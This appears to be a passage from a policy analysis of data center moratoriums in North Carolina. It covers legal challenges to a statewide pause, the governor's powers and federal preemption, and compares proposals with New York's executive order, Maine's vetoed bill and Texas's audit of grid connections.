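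A statewide pause would not need newspaper notices, a schedule of work or findings about alternatives. It could apply in Rural Hall, in Yadkinville and on Forsyth County land where zoning allows data centers by right. Amanda Robertson, who chaired the Chatham County board when it adopted its moratorium, was among those who called for a statewide one in October.

The legislature could also change the down-zoning rule, which is an ordinary state law. An exception for data centers would let counties apply new standards to industrial land without every owner's consent. Lawmakers could pass that exception without a statewide pause, and it might help Forsyth more than another six months of study.

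State lawmakers still have to respect the state and federal constitutions. Eco TIP West argued that both protected its vested rights as property, and a developer whose project the state stopped could make the same argument. House Bill 1189 had no clause on pending applications, but a new bill could copy the exemptions in section 160D-107. That would reduce the legal risk but allow projects like Charlotte's two approved campuses to go ahead.

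NC WARN's request to freeze "current data center development" would be the hardest to defend if it covered projects that already have permits.

Landowners could also argue that a pause takes their property without compensation. In a 2002 case about land around Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court declined to treat moratoriums totaling 32 months as automatic takings, according to the UNC School of Government. Judges instead weigh the owner's economic loss and investment expectations against the character of the government's action. They consider the property as a whole, not just its value during the pause. But the Court said pauses longer than a year may deserve special skepticism.

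By that standard, a two-year moratorium on data centers would probably survive most claims. It would be shorter than the Tahoe moratoriums, and most owners could still farm the land or build something else. A developer who had paid a high price for a site and prepared it only for a data center would have a better case. A permanent ban would carry more legal risk than a pause, though owners would still have other uses for their land.

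### Whether Governor Stein could order a freeze

NC WARN wants Stein to impose a moratorium without waiting for lawmakers. There appears to be no published legal opinion on whether he could. Section 160D-107 gives that power only to counties and cities.

Supporters of an order could point to the governor's control of much of the executive branch, including his power to appoint the heads of the Commerce Department and the Department of Environmental Quality. He could probably tell Commerce to stop recruiting data centers, another step NC WARN wants. He could also try to use emergency powers. When 72 counties were in severe drought in August, for example, he might have argued that large new water users threatened public supplies.

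Opponents would have stronger arguments against a general freeze. North Carolina's constitution forbids suspending laws without the consent of the people's representatives. If an applicant meets the legal requirements for an air permit, a governor's order to refuse it could amount to suspending the permit law. The governor also doesn't control county zoning boards or the Utilities Commission's decisions.

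Emergency powers wouldn't last long enough either. A statewide emergency declared by the governor expires after 30 days unless the Council of State, a group of statewide elected officials, agrees to continue it. Even with their agreement, it expires after 60 days unless the General Assembly extends it. A two-year emergency freeze would therefore need approval from the lawmakers NC WARN hoped to bypass. The July order by New York's governor is a weak precedent because it was issued under that state's constitution and laws.

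### Federal law

No federal law appears to override a state moratorium on building data centers. States have traditionally decided, or let local governments decide, what people may build on private land. Congress could pass a law that would override one, but had not done so by early December 2026.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws mainly targeted rules for the technology itself. It directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many of those rules, but not state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. An executive order also couldn't cancel a state moratorium by itself.

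Some kinds of pause could still conflict with federal law. Federal regulators oversee electricity transmission, so a state freeze on connecting data centers to high-voltage lines might be more likely to conflict than a freeze on building permits. The state might also be unable to stop a data center on federal land, such as a military base.

Federal telecommunications law limits state and local moratoriums on phone and broadband networks. Charlotte's zoning code puts data centers in the same category as telephone switching systems, and a state moratorium law that used the same category could be challenged under the federal law. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by limiting the pause to sites whose main purpose is storing and processing data.

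## Whether pauses change what gets built

Supporters of a statewide law say that a county's pause pushes projects into the next county. AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums* warns that projects may end up in "an adjacent area with weaker protections." Representatives Willis and McNeely expect a statewide pause to push projects into Virginia or Georgia. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation doubts that local pauses do much. He told Carolina Journal that few places have the electricity, transmission lines, water and land that a large data center needs, so most pauses apply where none would be built anyway.

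Sanders partly agrees with the supporters. He thinks a pause in a county that has the infrastructure may delay a project or push it to a neighboring county. He and the supporters differ mainly on how many of the 30 or more North Carolina governments with pauses could have hosted a large site.

To test these predictions, someone would have to list the projects proposed in each place before its pause and follow what each developer did next.

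| Prediction | What the list would show |
|---|---|
| Local pauses move projects to the next county | Developers withdraw and apply nearby |
| A statewide pause moves projects to the next state | The same developers apply in Virginia, Georgia or South Carolina |
| Most local pauses stop nothing | Few places had applications before the pause, and few get any afterward |
| Pauses only delay projects | Developers file again at the same site when the pause ends |

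Nobody appears to have published a list of the data center projects that local pauses in North Carolina stopped or moved elsewhere. Such a list would be hard to compile because developers often pitch one project in several places, so an application in the next county might have come anyway. Charlotte also has no record of the developers who would have applied, because the city isn't accepting applications during its pause.

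### The evidence in North Carolina

Surry and Alamance counties had no proposals when they adopted their pauses, which fits Sanders' view. Chatham County's case doesn't, because Eco TIP West sued instead of leaving when the pause covered its 750-megawatt site, which North State Journal described as zoned for heavy industry. If the company had moved to another county, it probably would have lost its place in Duke Energy's queue for power. A developer at an earlier stage would have less to lose by moving.

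WhiteFiber's plan for Yadkinville comes closest to a project relocating to avoid a pause. Part of the site's appeal was that the county's pause didn't apply there. But the company announced the plan on the day the county adopted the pause, so it had presumably chosen the site earlier. The plan is evidence that developers consider pauses when they choose land, but WhiteFiber didn't abandon another site because of one.

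Charlotte's pause exempts the two approved campuses, so it has not reduced what is under construction there, although it may reduce what comes next.

Nationally, more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions by August 2026, blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion in projects, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). That total doesn't show whether the restrictions changed what got built, because it combines blocked projects with delayed ones, and some may have moved elsewhere.

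### Older cases outside the state

Singapore offers the best evidence that a pause can move projects. Its three-year moratorium, which began in 2019, pushed investment toward Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, according to *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* (2026) by the market research firm DC Byte. DC Byte gives no figures for how much moved. Singapore is smaller than Guilford County, and Johor and Batam are just across the water, so its moratorium was geographically more like a county's pause than a state's.

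The AI Now Institute's American example is a project by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi. The institute points out that the same people still breathe the air and drink the water. The move followed local opposition, not a moratorium, and the new site was in a neighboring community as well as a neighboring state. The example therefore supports both sides' claim that projects move, but it doesn't show that a pause would cause them to.

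### What Charlotte did with its pause

Charlotte's council approved its 150-day pause unanimously. Council member Renee Johnson said that a year earlier she called a moratorium "the 'm word,'" Fahey (2026) reports in *Data center pause highlights growth debate*. Rob Nanfelt, who leads a real estate and building coalition, supported a task force on data center rules but worried about the council's intentions for "whatever the next step is."

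The city planned to spend the first 75 days on study and the second 75 on proposing any changes to its code. It completed much of the study. Staff looked at other governments' rules, brought a community focus group together with technical experts and held six public engagement sessions. A task force with members from land use, infrastructure and environmental fields began a series of seven meetings. The World Resources Institute finished its report.

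The city did not complete the second part. According to the City of Charlotte, this work remains for the extension, which ends no later than 18 October 2027:

- The task force will review research, meet policy experts and settle its recommendations.
- A consultant will help write detailed requirements for reducing harm, along with the policy language.
- Staff will bring in more experts and coordinate with the agencies that control matters outside the city's power.

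With the extension, the pause could last more than three times as long as the council first planned. Most of the work so far has been gathering information and hearing from residents, and the harder job of turning that into enforceable rules is still ahead. Douglas Welton, who chairs the city's planning commission, told Fahey that the 2024 limit on down-zoning would restrict what the council could do when the pause ends. Developers with suitably zoned land might build roughly what they would have built without the pause.

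### Pauses that ended in rules or a ban

Most data center pauses are too recent to have ended in new rules. Hill County, Texas, replaced its moratorium with a checklist for large developments, but only after developers sued. The county had adopted the moratorium just the month before, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. The lawsuit ended the pause before the county could have studied much, so Hill County is a better example of how quickly a county with little legal authority may have to retreat than of a pause that worked as intended.

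Groton, Connecticut, followed a one-year pause with a permanent ban. Opponents of a moratorium who suspect that a pause is really a ban can cite Groton, though the ban has a higher size threshold and allows some buildings that the pause had stopped.

### New York's executive order

New York's legislature passed a moratorium bill on 4 June 2026, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would pause state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year, down from the three years lawmakers originally proposed. The final report on data centers' effects would come no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). The pause would have ended at least six months earlier.

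Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work, ABC11 reported. On 14 July she signed Executive Order No. 62 instead. It applies to data centers that use or could use 50 megawatts or more, counting facilities on the same or adjoining land as one, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

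The order applies to one agency, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, which must set aside applications for discretionary permits. Officials can refuse these permits, which include some air, water and wetlands permits, after weighing a project's effects. The department can still process applications it found complete before 14 July and handle routine registrations. Local governments can keep issuing zoning approvals and building permits. A large project that needs only local approval may therefore go ahead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

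The pause lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide environmental impact study. The study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul's office expects the pause to last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit, as Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out. Several other tasks do have deadlines:

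| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Framework for the benefits that developers should offer communities | Mid-September 2026 |
| Working group's report on connecting data centers to the grid | Mid-October 2026 |
| Technical conference on grid connections | 31 December 2026 |
| White paper proposing rules for large connections | 12 February 2027 |
| Review of water withdrawal rules | July 2027 |
| Environmental impact study | None |

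New York agencies can't carry out environmental reviews of individual data center projects while they prepare the statewide study, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Developers will have to start or resume those reviews after the pause, so some projects will be delayed for longer than the pause lasts.

### The order's effects so far

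No one appears to have published a count of the projects that developers have withdrawn from New York or moved elsewhere since July. The public information is about which projects the order covers.

DataBank's expansion in Orangetown falls outside the pause. The second phase would use 15 megawatts, and the company's lawyer said both phases together stay below 50, according to the Rockland County Business Journal (2026). The local planning board slowed the project anyway by requiring a deeper environmental review. Blockfusion's campus in Niagara Falls would start at 25 megawatts but is supposed to grow past 50. DC Byte's analysts think building in phases is unlikely to exempt it from the pause.

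Some developers may build smaller. Davis Polk advised clients to consider whether they could restructure projects to fall below 50 megawatts. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) warns that a project designed for that limit could still be covered if the legislature's 20-megawatt threshold became law.

A 300-megawatt proposal in Tonawanda was already on hold in June because of a backlog at the state's grid operator, the Rockefeller Institute reported. The developer called this a temporary delay. If the grid operator takes longer than the environmental study, the moratorium will have added little delay. The moratorium is more likely to affect a 635-megawatt proposal near Massena, since its 316 diesel generators would probably require a state air permit.

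Estimates of what New York could lose vary widely. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the grid, but DC Byte counted only a little more than 2 gigawatts in committed and early-stage projects. Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk* valued the projects due by 2030 at $10 billion. Many of the grid requests might never have led to construction even without a moratorium, so a shorter queue next year wouldn't prove that the moratorium had driven away much development.

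DC Byte thinks companies that need to be near New York City's customers are unlikely to leave over a one-year pause, but early-stage projects that could go anywhere might move or be canceled. By this reasoning, North Carolina may have more to lose, because a large AI campus in a rural county often doesn't need to be near its users. A two-year pause would also give developers more reason to leave than a one-year pause. But New York had not attracted the largest hyperscale sites before its order, so even a full record of the order's effects would be an imperfect guide for North Carolina.

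Developers who wait out a pause could all resume their projects at once. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* warns that delayed projects could crowd the queue for grid connections when permitting resumes.

The same law firm thought lawsuits were likely, although nobody had filed one when it wrote in July. Developers could challenge the governor's authority to suspend permits, and those who had already invested heavily could claim vested rights. No challenge appears to have become public by early December.

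The stronger pressure has come from people who want the state to do more. Assemblymember Anna Kelles welcomed the order in July but urged Hochul to sign the legislature's bill as well. According to Kelles in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, the bill would require separate utility rates so that data centers pay for their own electricity, drinking water and wastewater. The order only asks regulators to consider ways of covering such costs. The bill was still on its way to the governor on 2 December, when supporters rallied for it, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

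### Maine, Texas and the states next door

Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York's did. It would have stopped data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026 because it had no exemption for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. She said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill with that exemption. She later created a council by executive order to recommend how the state should handle data centers, according to LexisNexis' *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States*.

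Person County could become North Carolina's version of Jay. Because the county hopes for a Microsoft project, a moratorium bill might lose votes unless it includes an exemption. But other counties would then want exemptions too, and a pause with enough exemptions would change very little.

Texas has instead paused approvals of grid connections. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators and the grid operator to audit every data center seeking a connection before approving any more, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects were seeking connections. The audit could remove speculative projects from the queue without stopping serious ones for long, but the length of the halt will depend on how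 quickly officials can check so many projects.

Counts of states considering a moratorium have risen slowly. MultiState, which tracks legislation, found 14 bills in 11 states in March. The Rockefeller Institute counted 14 states in June, but its list omits North Carolina, where House Bill 1189 had been pending since May. The latest count, by McGuireWoods in August, was at least 15 states. The June list also omits New Mexico, where lawmakers plan a bill for 2027, according to *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session* (Davis, 2026).

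Most of these bills have failed to advance. Proposals in Georgia, Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin all died without a floor vote (ION Analytics, 2026). Local pauses have spread much further. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

The bills bear on the argument that a pause would send projects to the next state. Virginia, the first alternative Willis and McNeely named, began taxing data centers' electricity use in July, DC Byte notes. Lawmakers there have proposed moratoriums for the session that starts in January, according to Henrico Citizen's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session*. South Carolina lawmakers proposed stopping local approvals for sites as small as 5 megawatts. Neither state has adopted a pause,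 so both remain open to projects that North Carolina delays. But a developer can't be sure either will stay open for two years.

### How New York's terms compare with North Carolina's proposals

| | New York's order | New York's bill | House Bill 1189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 50 MW | 20 MW | 100 MW |
| Length | Until the study is final | One year | Two years |
| Approvals stopped | Discretionary state environmental permits | State permits | State and local approvals for siting |
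| Current status | In force | Awaiting the governor | Stalled in committee |

House Bill 1189 would cover fewer sites than New York's order but stop them more completely. The order would block a 60-megawatt data center that needed a discretionary state permit, while the bill would let it go ahead. The bill would also block a 250-megawatt campus that needed only local approvals, which the order would allow.

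New York's pause can't end until its study is finished, which assures residents of a study but leaves developers without a firm end date. House Bill 1189 instead sets a date for both the study and the end of the pause, and permits would resume even if the study were late. Neither guarantees that new rules will be in force when the pause ends.

The four groups that made the October demand want a two-year pause on hyperscale sites, the same length as in House Bill 1189. NC WARN's petition to Governor Stein relies on the governor, as New York's approach did, but it asks for far more than Governor Hochul ordered, since her order did not affect local permits or completed applications.

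Even if Stein had the power to issue an order like Hochul's, it would also do less than hers did. In most counties, an order limited to state permits could delay a new campus that needed an air permit for its generators. It would probably not affect Amazon's buildings in Richmond County, whose generators received state permits in August. Once Charlotte's own pause ends, the order might also fail to cover new sites there, because Mecklenburg County issues the air permits.
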